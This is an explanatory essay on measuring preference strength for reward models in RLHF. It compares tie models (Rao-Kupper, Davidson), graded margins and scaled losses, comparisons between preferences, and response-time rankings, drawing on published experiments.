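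Majority labels may therefore be a good way to choose among responses to one prompt, especially when the developer distrusts claims of strong feeling. But they make the sizes of the scores even less meaningful, and RLHF still adds those scores across prompts. If the majorities form a consistent ranking, the loss keeps falling as the gaps between scores widen, so the final sizes depend on when the developer stops training and how heavily the loss penalizes large scores.

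## What a tie label adds

In a plain pairwise comparison, a rater with no preference still has to pick an answer, and her pick looks like any other in the data. A tie button lets her record that she has no preference, which separates preferences too weak to report from the rest.

### Forced choices between similar answers

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, give an example from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of human comparisons. A user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. Ten reward models trained on the dataset in an earlier study scored the chosen response only 0.0027 higher on average, and many other pairs also had average gaps close to zero.

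These small gaps don't prove that the raters were indifferent. Another example compares a list of themes in *Oliver Twist* with a rambling answer about poverty and raising children. The average gap is 0.0, but a reader could easily prefer one of these answers, and the reward models may have failed to learn why.

An even split is ambiguous even when many raters label the same pair. If 100 raters divide 50–50 between a formal answer and a casual one, they may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer the formal answer and half the casual one. With a tie button, the indifferent group might give 90 ties and five votes each way, while the divided group would still split 50–50.

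Some developers have nevertheless ruled ties out, as Anthropic did with the eight-point scale that Lambert shows.

### Two models of a tie

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties more than fifty years ago. Their formulas are easiest to write using a response's strength, s, which is e raised to the power of its score. In the original model, the chance of choosing A over B is s_A / (s_A + s_B), and a strength ratio of 9 to 1 corresponds to a reward gap of ln 9, or 2.20.

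Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that a rater perceives the gap between two options with some random error and reports a tie if the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold. If the threshold is α and θ = e^α, the probabilities are

P(A over B) = s_A / (s_A + θ·s_B)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)·s_A·s_B / [(s_A + θ·s_B)(s_B + θ·s_A)]

The probability of choosing B has the same form as that of choosing A, with the two strengths swapped. When θ is 1, the threshold is zero and the formulas reduce to the Bradley-Terry model, and a higher θ makes ties more likely.

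Davidson (1970) started from the ratio between wins. In the Bradley-Terry model, if A is nine times as strong as B, it wins nine times as often. Davidson wanted to keep this property among the comparisons that don't end in a tie, which Rao and Kupper's model doesn't do. He made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths, the square root of their product. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, write the three outcomes as proportions:

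A wins : B wins : tie = s_A : s_B : δ·√(s_A·s_B)

The parameter δ sets how common ties are. With δ = 1 and equal strengths, the proportions of A wins, B wins and ties are 1 : 1 : 1, so one comparison in three is a tie. With the same δ and strengths of 9 for A and 1 for B, the square root of their product is 3, so the proportions are 9 : 1 : 3. Out of 13 comparisons, A wins 9, B wins 1, and 3 are ties.

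The table compares this with Rao and Kupper's model, with θ set to 2 so that equal responses also tie one time in three.

| Strengths of A and B | Reward gap | Ties, Davidson (δ = 1) | Ties, Rao and Kupper (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 and 1 | 1.39 | 29% | 22% |
| 9 and 1 | 2.20 | 23% | 13% |
| 100 and 1 | 4.61 | 9% | 1.5% |

Both models make ties most likely when the responses are equally strong, but they disagree about how quickly ties disappear as the gap grows.

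### Dropping ties or splitting them

Most developers who train on preferences discard ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) cite two examples in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. The developers of Meta's Llama 3 used only pairs in which raters had marked one response as better or significantly better, and discarded pairs of similar responses. The developers of Alibaba's Qwen2 scored several responses to each prompt with a reward model and kept the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones.

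Chatbot Arena keeps ties in its ratings but counts each one as both a win and a loss for each model. The slides *Extended Bradley-Terry models* (2010) describe a similar method, counting a tie as half a win for each side, as a crude alternative to modelling ties.

Suppose 100 raters compare two greetings, and 80 report a tie, 18 prefer A, and 2 prefer B. Another 100 raters compare two dosages, and none report a tie, 90 prefer A, and 10 prefer B.

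| | Greetings | Dosages |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for A, ties, votes for B | 18, 80, 2 | 90, 0, 10 |
| Reward gap without the ties | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Reward gap with ties split in half | 0.32 | 2.20 |
| Reward gap in Davidson's model | 0.87 | 5.31 |

Dropping the ties makes the two preferences look equally strong, because 18 to 2 is the same ratio as 90 to 10. Splitting the ties, or fitting Davidson's model to both pairs with a single δ, makes the dosage gap six or seven times as large as the greeting gap. The tie button therefore gives the developer some information about intensity that would otherwise be lost.

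Even a model that includes ties can discard some of this information. Firth and colleagues explain that the fit in Davidson's model depends only on each option's wins plus half its ties, and on the total number of ties in the dataset, not on which pairs were tied. In the example about tone, the indifferent group and the divided group would both produce a gap of zero, so the developer would have to look at the ties themselves to tell the groups apart.

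### Training language models on ties

Chen and colleagues tested whether DPO gains anything from tied pairs. For Chinese-to-English translation, they had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations of a sentence formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind, while a smaller French-to-English dataset had about 800 of each. In a third task, summarizing posts, they treated the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt as a tie.

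Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring response marked as the winner, lowered performance in all three tasks. This supports the common practice of dropping ties, at least when the alternative is to label them as wins.

They then replaced the Bradley-Terry formula in DPO with Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's, and labelled the tied pairs as ties. In both versions, they chose the parameter so that equal responses would tie half the time. (They write Davidson's formula with an extra factor of 2, so their parameter of 1 is equivalent to δ = 2 here.)

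When two responses are evenly matched, ordinary DPO pushes the system towards the marked one from the start of training, even if the rater picked it at random. In these versions, a tie label has no effect until the system begins to favour one response, and then it pushes the gap between the two back towards zero.

When trained on clear and tied pairs together, both versions performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and the resulting systems stayed closer to their starting point. The advantage is therefore modest if a developer cares only about output quality. But when Chen and colleagues tested 3,980 new clear translation pairs and as many tied ones, they found that the reward gaps had changed a great deal.

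| Training method | Average gap, clear pairs | Average gap, tied pairs | Standard deviation, tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 0.7 | 13.2 |
| DPO with Rao and Kupper's model | 2.9 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| DPO with Davidson's model | 4.6 | 0.1 or less | 2.0 |

The system trained without ties had an average gap near zero on tied pairs only because large gaps in opposite directions cancelled out. It often implied a strong preference between two translations of almost equal quality. A system trained without ties therefore isn't neutral about small differences, because it has never seen an example of a difference that doesn't matter.

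Liu and colleagues studied raters whose preferences follow Rao and Kupper's model but who have to choose a winner every time. If they pick at random whenever they would have reported a tie, a Bradley-Terry model underestimates every reward gap, even with unlimited data. With θ = 5, a true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.58 and a true gap of 5 to 4.06, so the larger preference looks seven times as strong as the smaller one instead of five. This result assumes that the picks are random. If raters who would have reported a tie still lean slightly towards the better response, forced choices keep some information about weak preferences that a tie would hide.

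They also adjusted DPO to correct for this bias in datasets without ties. With a very small model, accuracy at predicting human choices rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. With a larger one, the adjusted version won 55.8% of decided comparisons against ordinary DPO when a Llama model judged, and 53.7% when a Qwen model did. These tests measure only the direction of preferences, so they can't confirm that the reward gaps are now the right size.

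Liu and colleagues also asked the same two models which pairs in HH-RLHF were equally good. Llama found 847 ties among more than 160,000 pairs, about 0.5%, and Qwen found 3,553, about 2%. The researchers then trained systems on datasets with different shares of tied pairs. Their method for ties did better against ordinary DPO as the share rose, and won well over half the time when every pair was a tie. But ordinary DPO was a weak baseline in that last case, because it was learning from winners that the labelling model considered no better than the losers.

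None of these experiments used ties reported by people. Both teams said they could not find suitable human data. Chen and colleagues treated translations as tied when their measured quality was close, but people may report ties for other reasons.

### What ties mean on a public leaderboard

People often report ties when they have the option. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, analysed about 160,000 votes from three Chatbot Arena datasets covering text, search and images. Roughly 30–40% of the votes in each dataset were ties.

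Rating systems such as Elo, which comes from chess, treat a tie as evidence that two models are equally good. After a tie, the higher-rated model loses points and the lower-rated one gains them. To test this assumption, Tang and colleagues ran four rating systems through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. They ran each system twice, once with updates after ties and once without.

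Ignoring ties when calculating the ratings made predictions slightly more accurate, even though the results to predict still included ties. The average relative improvement ranged from 0.5% for TrueSkill, a system designed for online games, to 3.0% for Elo. On the image dataset, Elo's accuracy rose from 42.8% to 45.1%, and the Bradley-Terry version's from 47.0% to 47.5%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random didn't help, so the ties themselves seem to have made the ratings worse.

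The researchers then looked for what makes a tie likely. GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 of the text prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the least subjective ones. On the most subjective prompts, users were more likely to pick a winner. The difference between the two models' ratings had almost no effect, except that ties were slightly less common (0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate) among the 10% of votes with the largest differences.

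Tang and colleagues conclude that a tie is stronger evidence about the prompt than about whether the models are equally able. If a user asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both say Paris. A tie is the right label, but moving their ratings closer together because of it would be a mistake.

This is less of a problem for reward models, which score responses. The two answers about Paris are about equally good, so their scores should be close. Rao and Kupper, like Davidson, assume that ties are more common when two options are similar in value. Chatbot Arena's ties therefore show that this assumption works badly when the options are whole models and each user sees only one answer from each, but they don't refute it in general.

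### What a rater may mean by a tie

A tie can mean that both answers are good, as with the two answers about Paris, or that both are bad. The gap between the answers is small in either case, but a developer would want to treat the two cases differently. If both answers give the same wrong dosage, a tie label doesn't show how much better a correct answer would be or push the system to find one. Liu and colleagues separated the two cases when they compared finished systems, by letting their model judges answer "Both" or "Neither". But to label ties, they asked only whether the responses were equally good.

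A rater may also report a tie because she can't tell which answer is better. Rao and Kupper's threshold fits this case well. *A Bayesian Look at the Rao-Kupper Model for Paired Comparisons* (2013) explains that the threshold reflects a judge's inability to discriminate between two items. But if one answer gives the right dosage and the other a wrong one, the rater may care a great deal about the difference she can't see. A developer who reads her tie as indifference would train the system to treat the two dosages as equally good. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a separate option for clips they couldn't compare, which avoids part of this problem.

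A rater may also choose a tie because she doesn't think the decision is worth the effort. Someone who asked a chat system a trivial question may click the tie button without finishing both answers. This tie contains some information about intensity, because a user who cared more would probably have kept reading. A paid annotator's tie, though, may only mean that she wanted to finish the batch.

People also have different thresholds for reporting a tie, just as they use graded scales differently, but a model with a single tie parameter applies the same threshold to everyone. Raters also give up nothing by voting instead of reporting a tie, so those with faint preferences can still exaggerate them by voting.

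### Weak preferences and strong ones

When a tie does mean indifference, it puts an upper limit on how strongly the rater prefers either answer. The rater saw both and didn't think the difference was worth reporting. This is useful when training can't improve the answers to every prompt at once, because the developer can let a system get slightly worse on such pairs in exchange for a real improvement elsewhere.

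For pairs not labeled as ties, the developer learns only that the preference was above the threshold. Preferences against an obvious typo and a dangerous dosage can both exceed it, and the dataset then counts both as wins without recording how strong each preference was.

In principle, the frequency of ties could reveal more about the reward gap, because ties become rarer as the gap grows. But the estimate would depend heavily on the formula. If raters tied on 1.5% of comparisons of a pair, Rao and Kupper's model with θ = 2 would imply a reward gap of about 4.6, and Davidson's with δ = 1 a gap of about 8.4. The developer couldn't tell from the ties alone which formula to use for such rare events, and raters who sometimes click the wrong button could easily produce a rate of 1.5%.

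Rao and Kupper, and Davidson, illustrated their models with data that show how much a tie option leaves out. In a 1958 experiment, 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon in pairs and recorded each preference as strong, moderate or mild, or reported no preference. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, reprints the full results and shows that one general model becomes the Bradley-Terry model on a two-grade scale and Rao and Kupper's model on a three-grade scale. To fit a model with only wins, losses and ties, a researcher has to merge the strong, moderate and mild preferences.

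When the secretaries compared ribbons 3 and 4, 26 preferred ribbon 3, one preferred ribbon 4 and three had no preference. When they compared ribbons 1 and 4, 24 preferred ribbon 1, four preferred ribbon 4 and two had no preference. The two results look similar when the grades of preference are merged, but 12 secretaries strongly preferred ribbon 3 to ribbon 4, while only four strongly preferred ribbon 1 to ribbon 4.

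## Margins from graded labels, compared preferences and response times

On a graded scale, a rater picks the better response and marks how much better it is, as the secretaries did with their typewriter ribbons. The grade is a word such as "slightly" or "much". A reward model learns from numbers, so a developer who wants to use the grades has to assign a number to each word.

### Two ways to use a grade in training

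A developer can add a margin, m, to the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

With a margin of m, a chosen response that leads the rejected one by m points has the same loss as a tie would have without the margin, so training keeps widening the gap. Each label pushes the gap wider with a strength of 1 − σ(gap − m). When the two scores are equal, that strength is 0.50 with no margin, 0.73 with a margin of 1 and 0.95 with a margin of 3.

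Alternatively, the developer can multiply the loss by m:

loss = −m · ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

This scaled Bradley-Terry loss has the same effect as putting m copies of the label in the dataset. The table shows how strongly a single label affects training under each method.

| Reward gap | Ordinary loss | Margin of 1 | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
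| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

At the start of training, the weight of 3 has the largest effect. By the time the gap reaches 3 points, the weighted label has almost no effect, while the label with a margin of 3 still has as much effect as an ordinary label does at the start. A weight therefore mainly affects which pairs the model learns first and which pair prevails when two conflict. A margin also changes the final size of the gap.

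Suppose again that raters choose the correct spelling in 990 of 1,000 pairs and the correct dosage in 990 of another 1,000. They mark every spelling choice "slightly better" and every dosage choice "much better", which the developer codes as 1 and 3. Ordinary training gives both faults a gap of 4.60. The scaled loss does too, because it multiplies the 990 labels and the 10 dissenting ones by the same number. With margins, the gaps are about 5.6 for the spelling and 7.6 for the dosage.

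The dosage now counts for more, but the 2-point difference comes from the developer's choice of 1 and 3 as margins. With margins of 1 and 100, the same labels would produce gaps of about 5.6 and 104.6. A grade shows that one preference is stronger than another, but the developer decides how much stronger.

Weights have more effect when raters disagree about a pair. If 60 raters mark A "slightly better" and 40 mark B "much better", ordinary training puts A ahead by 0.41. Adding margins of 1 and 3 leaves A ahead by 0.40. Scaling the loss by weights of 1 and 3 turns the 60 to 40 vote into 60 to 120, which puts B ahead by 0.69. Only the scaled loss lets a smaller group with stronger preferences win, so it also gives raters the most to gain by exaggerating.

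### Meta's four grades

Meta introduced the margin loss for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), raters wrote a prompt, chose one of two responses, and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons. It then trained three versions of the helpfulness reward model, one without margins and two with different sets of margins, and measured how often each version predicted the raters' choices on new pairs.

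| Margins, from strongest to weakest grade | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The margins raised accuracy by about half a percentage point overall and by up to 1.6 points on the strongest preferences. These gains are small, but accuracy is the wrong test of a margin's main purpose. It measures how often the chosen response gets the higher score, so a reward model could rank every pair correctly while giving the typo and the dosage equal weight.

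The grades seem to carry real information. Even without margins, the reward model predicted 79.1% of the "significantly better" choices but only 54.5% of the weakest ones. Meta's raters agreed with one another more often on pairs that differed more. This fits the three-day repeat test, in which stronger preferences were steadier.

As a side effect, the margins pushed scores towards the extremes and split them into two clusters, and larger margins did this more. Meta's developers warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift and suggested more work on calibrating the scores. The shift matters for trade-offs between prompts because RLHF adds up the scores. If most pairs end up with one good score and one bad score, giving the better poem adds nearly as much to the total as giving the better answer about a dosage.

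Strong grades also became less common during the project. Meta collected labels in weekly batches and used newer versions of the model to write the responses. As the model improved, the two responses were more often both good, and a growing share of the labels fell in the weakest grade. The margin therefore affected a smaller share of the labels, because the weakest grade had a margin of zero.

Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, with separate instructions for raters, rather than relying on the grades to weigh one against the other. It also left out any pair in which the rater had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one, because it assumed people would prefer the safer response. In both cases the developers, not the raters, decided what should count for more.

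A year later, Meta removed the margin from the reward model's loss for Llama 3, reporting that the improvement had shrunk as the dataset grew. It still used the grades to discard pairs of similar responses. If the aim is to predict choices, this is a good reason to drop the margin, because a model with enough binary labels can learn which response raters usually choose. But Whitfill and Slocum's theorem shows that collecting more binary labels would not let the developer work out how to weigh one prompt against another.

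### NVIDIA's comparison of margins and weights

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) proposed the scaled loss and compared it with the margin loss on the same data. Three to five annotators, hired through Scale AI, judged each pair of responses. They rated each response on several five-point scales, then marked one as slightly better, better or much better and wrote a short justification. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not report a tie.

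The instructions defined each grade. "Slightly better" was for minor differences and matters of taste, when the two responses were equally correct and followed the prompt equally well. "Much better" was for cases such as one correct answer and one incorrect one. In one example from the guidelines, the prompt asks for a list with lower-case letters as markers. One response uses capital letters and gets some facts about respiration wrong, so the other is graded "much better".

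Such definitions help annotators use the scale in the same way, but the grade then measures how a pair fits the developer's rules, which may differ from how much the annotator cares. An answer is "much better" whether the other one gives a wrong dosage or a wrong date for a minor battle, so both pairs get the same margin in training.

Even with these instructions, annotators agreed only moderately. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalizes larger disagreements more and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels. It rose to 0.843 after they kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where even those three were far apart. Much of this rise came automatically from removing labels that disagreed.

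The cleaning also removed some pairs that could help measure intensity. If two annotators say that A is much better and a third says that B is, the pair is dropped, although all three may feel strongly. Wang and colleagues also left out the 22% of pairs whose average grade rounded to zero. Those pairs could have helped the reward model learn which differences hardly matter, as the tied translations did in the experiments with DPO.

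They trained reward models on the remaining 6,766 pairs, starting either from a Llama chat model or from a reward model already trained to predict the five-point helpfulness ratings. They used RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tests, to measure how often each reward model scored the better of two responses higher. In a separate experiment, they trained chat systems by DPO with the three losses and tested them on Arena Hard, where a GPT-4 model judges the answers.

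| Loss | RewardBench, from the chat model | RewardBench, from the ratings model | Arena Hard after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 | 52.8 |
| With margins | 91.5 | 93.0 | 52.6 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 | 52.9 |

The scaled loss produced the best reward model from both starting points, by 1.2 points in one case and 0.7 in the other. Wang and colleagues reported each model's best score among several saved versions, so the lead may partly reflect the choice of version. The margin loss scored the same overall as the ordinary loss because a gain of 4.1 points on safety tests offset drops elsewhere, including 3.1 points on reasoning.

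In the DPO experiment, the grades made no measurable difference. The three systems' Arena Hard scores were within 0.3 points of one another, while the uncertainty in each was nearly 3 points. These results are too close to support modelling the strength of preferences, though Wang and colleagues take the scaled version's slight lead as support for it.

The model trained only to predict helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench. Its scores stay between 0 and 4, and each point has a stated meaning, such as "mostly helpful" for a 3. The best Bradley-Terry model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on the same benchmark, and Wang and colleagues say that these scores can be interpreted only relative to those of other responses to the same prompt. Using grades in the loss had improved the reward model's accuracy but had not given its points a fixed meaning.

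NVIDIA later published a successor dataset, HelpSteer3, but most developers, as Lambert notes, still drop the grades before training.

### What a stronger grade costs the rater

Raters at Meta and NVIDIA gave up nothing by choosing the strongest grade. Under the scaled loss, a rater who chose it for every pair would have three times the influence of one who always chose "slightly better".

Clear definitions provide some protection against exaggeration, because a developer can check a grade against them. If an annotator marks "much better" when both answers are correct and differ only in tone, a reviewer can see the mistake, and NVIDIA's cleaning would probably discard her label as an outlier. But this also makes the grade less personal, since a developer can audit whether an answer is correct but not how much someone minds a cheerful tone.

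### Margins from a reward model

Human grades are expensive, so some researchers calculate margins from a reward model's scores. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) adjusts the margin during training according to how confident the reward model is, and reports better accuracy and results on later tasks. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reviews other methods that average the score gap across several reward models or use one model's gaps as offsets in DPO.

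These margins contain no new information from people if the reward model learned only from binary labels. The hospital and the magazine in Whitfill and Slocum's proof would give identical labels, so the same training procedure would produce identical reward models and margins for both. If the reward model gives the typo pair and the dosage pair a gap of 4.60 each, they also get the same margin, and the next round of training reinforces the mistake of treating them as equally important.

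Such margins can still improve a reward model. Models trained on the same labels may disagree about a pair because it is mislabeled, and a small margin then limits the damage. A reward model can also apply what it learned from thousands of pairs to a pair with only one label. Both help a developer make better use of the choices raters have already made. To learn how much raters care, however, the developer has to start with a reward model trained on more information, such as graded labels, or ask the raters another question.

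### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu and colleagues propose asking a rater to compare two of her own preferences. Suppose she prefers answer A to B on one prompt, and answer C to D on another. She then says which preference is stronger. She doesn't need a scale, so raters don't have to agree on what "much better" means.

Because the prompts can differ, the question captures trade-offs that ordinary comparisons miss. The hospital would say its preference about the dosage is stronger than its preference about the poem, and the magazine would say the opposite, so their datasets would no longer be identical.

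A few such answers don't determine the sizes of most gaps, but a rater who compares enough gaps can measure one in units of another. Suppose a poem has three versions, and the step from the worst to the middle one matters to her as much as the step from the middle one to the best. Going from worst to best is then worth two steps, so if the dosage improvement matters more to her than that, it is worth more than two steps.

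Chittepu and colleagues trace this idea to MACBETH, a 1994 method that helps decision-makers build cardinal scales by comparing differences in attractiveness. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 theorem showing that, under reasonable assumptions, a ranking of all such differences determines every utility up to the choice of a zero point and a unit. In practice, the available prompts may not provide all the differences needed. If the dosage is worth more than the whole distance between the worst poem and the best, comparisons with poems can only show that it is worth more, and the rater needs other prompts with gaps of intermediate size.

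In training, the gap for the weaker preference becomes the margin for the stronger one:

loss = −ln σ(gap_stronger − gap_weaker)

If the weaker gap is 2 and the stronger gap is 1, the push on the stronger gap is 0.73. Once the stronger gap reaches 4, the push falls to 0.12. Chittepu and colleagues treat the weaker gap as a fixed number at each step, because otherwise the system could reduce the loss by shrinking that gap until it favoured the wrong response. They also keep the margin between 0 and 10 and calculate it from a slowly changing copy of the system, because training was unstable without these measures.

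### What the experiments on compared preferences found

For most of their experiments, Chittepu and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models had scored the responses. They treated the difference between two responses' scores as the true strength of a preference and used it to decide which of two preferences was stronger, so no person compared any preferences. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on about 60,000 preference pairs, combined into 120,000 comparisons of preferences.

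They combined the pairs in two ways. Random sampling drew two preferences at a time, and each preference appeared in about four comparisons. The strongest preferences were nearly always the stronger side, and the weakest almost never were. Since only the stronger side receives a push, this is much like giving strong preferences more weight. Iterative sampling matched every preference with two weaker ones, so weak and strong preferences had equal weight.

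| Training method | Accuracy on new pairs | Correlation with the true strengths | Wins against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | |
| Margins from the true strengths | 71.9% | 0.34 | 61.3% |
| Weights from the true strengths | 72.1% | 0.34 | 53.7% |
| Compared preferences, iterative | 80.0% | 0.24 | 57.8% |
| Compared preferences, random | 71.1% | 0.36 | 62.4% |

Iterative sampling was about 8 points more accurate than the next best method, even though some of the others used the true strengths directly. But its reward gaps followed the true strengths less closely than those of ordinary DPO, and its responses won less often than those from random sampling. Chittepu and colleagues explain that it predicted more weak preferences correctly and fewer strong ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore choose the system whose reward gaps least reflected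 the strength of preferences.

The gain in accuracy may have little to do with preference strength. When the researchers reversed up to half of the labels at random, the accuracy of iterative sampling rose slightly, even though labels with half of them reversed contain no information about which preference is stronger. The 8-point gain therefore seems to come mostly from another part of the method, such as the form of the loss or the mix of pairs. Correct labels do matter for the correlation with the true strengths and for the share of wins, which both fell as the labels got worse.

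The results also complicate NVIDIA's finding that weights work better than margins. The two methods had almost the same accuracy in this experiment, but the system trained with margins beat ordinary DPO 61.3% of the time, while the one trained with weights beat it 53.7% of the time. Neither method seems to be better in general.

The researchers decided the wins with UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback. Its choices matched GPT-4.1-mini's on only 69% of 512 prompts. Random sampling had a smaller lead on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate benchmark, where it won 14.2% of comparisons after a correction for length, against 12.4% for margins from the true strengths and 11.7% for ordinary DPO.

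A more realistic test used 5,000 preference pairs and random sampling, and GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences without seeing the scores. The resulting system won 62.2% of the time against ordinary DPO, compared with 56.9% for margins from UltraFeedback's scores. Its accuracy was 63.0%, about the same as ordinary DPO's 62.8% and lower than the 64.0% from weights. All the methods did about equally well on RewardBench, and on AlpacaEval 2.0 the system's lead over the score margins was within the error bars. The evidence for better responses therefore comes mainly from UltraRM's evaluations.

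Nobody has shown that people find these comparisons easy. Chittepu and colleagues call the question cognitively natural because it needs only one binary answer, but a rater has to understand two prompts and four responses to give it. If one prompt is about medicine and the other about contract law, few raters could judge both. Iterative sampling would also need many labels. If a preference is stronger than only a tenth of the others, a developer would have to try about 20 random comparisons to find two weaker ones, though some of the other 18 could be useful elsewhere.

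Asking a rater to compare her preferences does make her give something up when she exaggerates. She can't call both preferences the stronger one, so she can only overstate one by understating the other. She can still gain by misreporting if she knows what other raters want. Suppose everyone wants correct dosages, but raters split evenly over tone. If she falsely claims to care more about tone, she moves the system towards the tone she prefers, while the other raters' labels keep the dosages correct. She gives up little, because correct dosages were going to win anyway.

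### Ranking preferences by response time

A developer may also be able to estimate intensity without asking raters more questions. People tend to decide faster when one option is much better than the other, and labelling software can record how long each choice takes. Response times are informative but unreliable, and Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to learn from signals of this kind.

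Some annotators are faster than others, so a ten-second choice may be quick for one and slow for another. ResponseRank therefore groups comparisons, for example by annotator, and ranks them from fastest to slowest only within each group, ignoring how many seconds separate them. The method assumes only that faster choices within a group tend to reflect stronger preferences.

The reward model then learns to put its gaps in the same order. Kaufmann and colleagues add an anchor with a fixed value of 0 to the bottom of each ranking and use the Plackett-Luce model, which builds a ranking by choosing one item at a time. For two comparisons with reward gaps g₁ and g₂, where the first was faster, the probability of the observed ranking is

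P = e^(g₁) / (e^(g₁) + e^(g₂) + 1) × e^(g₂) / (e^(g₂) + 1)

The 1 in each denominator is the anchor, since e⁰ = 1. The loss is −ln P. If the gaps are 2 and 1, in the right order, P is 0.49 and the loss is 0.72. If they are 1 and 2, P drops to 0.22 and the loss rises to 1.53. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is 0.44 in both cases, because it calculates a separate loss for each pair and adds them. The anchor also pushes every gap to be positive, so the model learns the direction of each preference too. With one comparison in a group, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

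Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on simulated raters who worked at different speeds and whose true utilities they knew. Each full training set had 50 comparisons with simulated response times. ResponseRank needed only 61–83% of the data to match the accuracy of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, depending on how the researchers simulated the choices.

They also measured the correlation between the sizes of the predicted and true gaps, ignoring direction. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

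| Simulated raters | Bradley-Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank without groups | ResponseRank with shuffled times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Bradley-Terry errors | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Choices and times from a psychological model | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

The Bradley-Terry model learned a good deal about intensity from choices alone, with correlations of about 0.5, which supports its defenders. But the model should work best in simulations like this one, where all the raters judged the same kind of item and the researchers set the size of their errors. ResponseRank did better when response times were informative. Without the groups, or with shuffled times, it did worse than a method that ignores response times, so a developer who groups raters badly could lose information about intensity.

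### What happened with real response times

For a test on human preferences, Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of responses and marked their preference as clear or slight. They trained reward models on it 30 times with different splits of the data, ranking the comparisons by response time, stated preference strength or agreement among the annotators.

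Response time worked poorly. The researchers suggest that the annotation task was the cause, because the recorded time also included grading the preference, judging helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and writing justifications. Response time might work better in a study where people only choose, but the simulations are not evidence for this, because the researchers built the link between speed and preference strength into them.

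Reading time is likely to be a problem even in a simpler task. A rater may spot a typo in two seconds and need a minute to check a dosage against a reference. Ranking preferences by speed would then put the typo above the dosage. Analyzing each rater separately doesn't help, because the same person made both choices. A developer could group comparisons by length or subject, but could then no longer rank the typo against the dosage, which was the reason for measuring intensity.

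Treating faster answers as stronger preferences also creates the wrong incentives. A rater normally has to give something up to show that she cares, but here she makes her preference count for more by spending less time on it. An annotator who clicks through a batch without reading would produce some of its "strongest" preferences. If users knew about the method, those who wanted more influence would answer faster.

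Stated strength improved the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 0.6 points over the Bradley-Terry model, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). Kaufmann and colleagues point out that stated strength is noisy, and that their method can rank two comparisons only if the annotator gave them different grades.

That restriction has an advantage the researchers don't discuss. They grouped stated strengths by annotator, so someone who marks every preference as clear produces no rankings and gains no extra influence. She can rank one preference higher only by grading another lower. Ranking each annotator's grades separately therefore gives developers some of the protection of a budget, using labels that many already collect, and it works even if some annotators use the strongest grade more readily than others. It can't show whether one annotator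 cares more than another overall, but neither can an equal budget for everyone.

### Agreement and vote counts

Agreement was the most useful signal in the MultiPref experiment. It raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points, and ResponseRank matched the final Bradley-Terry result with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement requires several labels for each pair. A developer who now buys one label per pair would have to buy four, so even with 30% fewer pairs they would need nearly three times as many labels.

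The improvement also doesn't show that agreement measures intensity. RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model scores better responses higher, and giving more weight to pairs with reliable labels during training can improve that. Ranking by agreement would put the typo above a dosage that confuses half the raters, because nearly everyone rejects the typo.

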